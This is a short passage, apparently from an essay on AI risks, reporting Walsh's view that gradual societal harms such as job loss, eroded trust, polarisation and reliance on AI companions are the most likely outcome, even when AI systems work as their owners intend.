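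Slower harms may also get too little attention. Walsh considers the most probable outcome to be a gradual breakdown in which people lose their jobs, stop trusting what they read, grow further apart politically and replace their friends with AI companions. Brahmavihari Swami had similar fears about AI companions. All of this could happen even if AI systems do exactly what their owners want.
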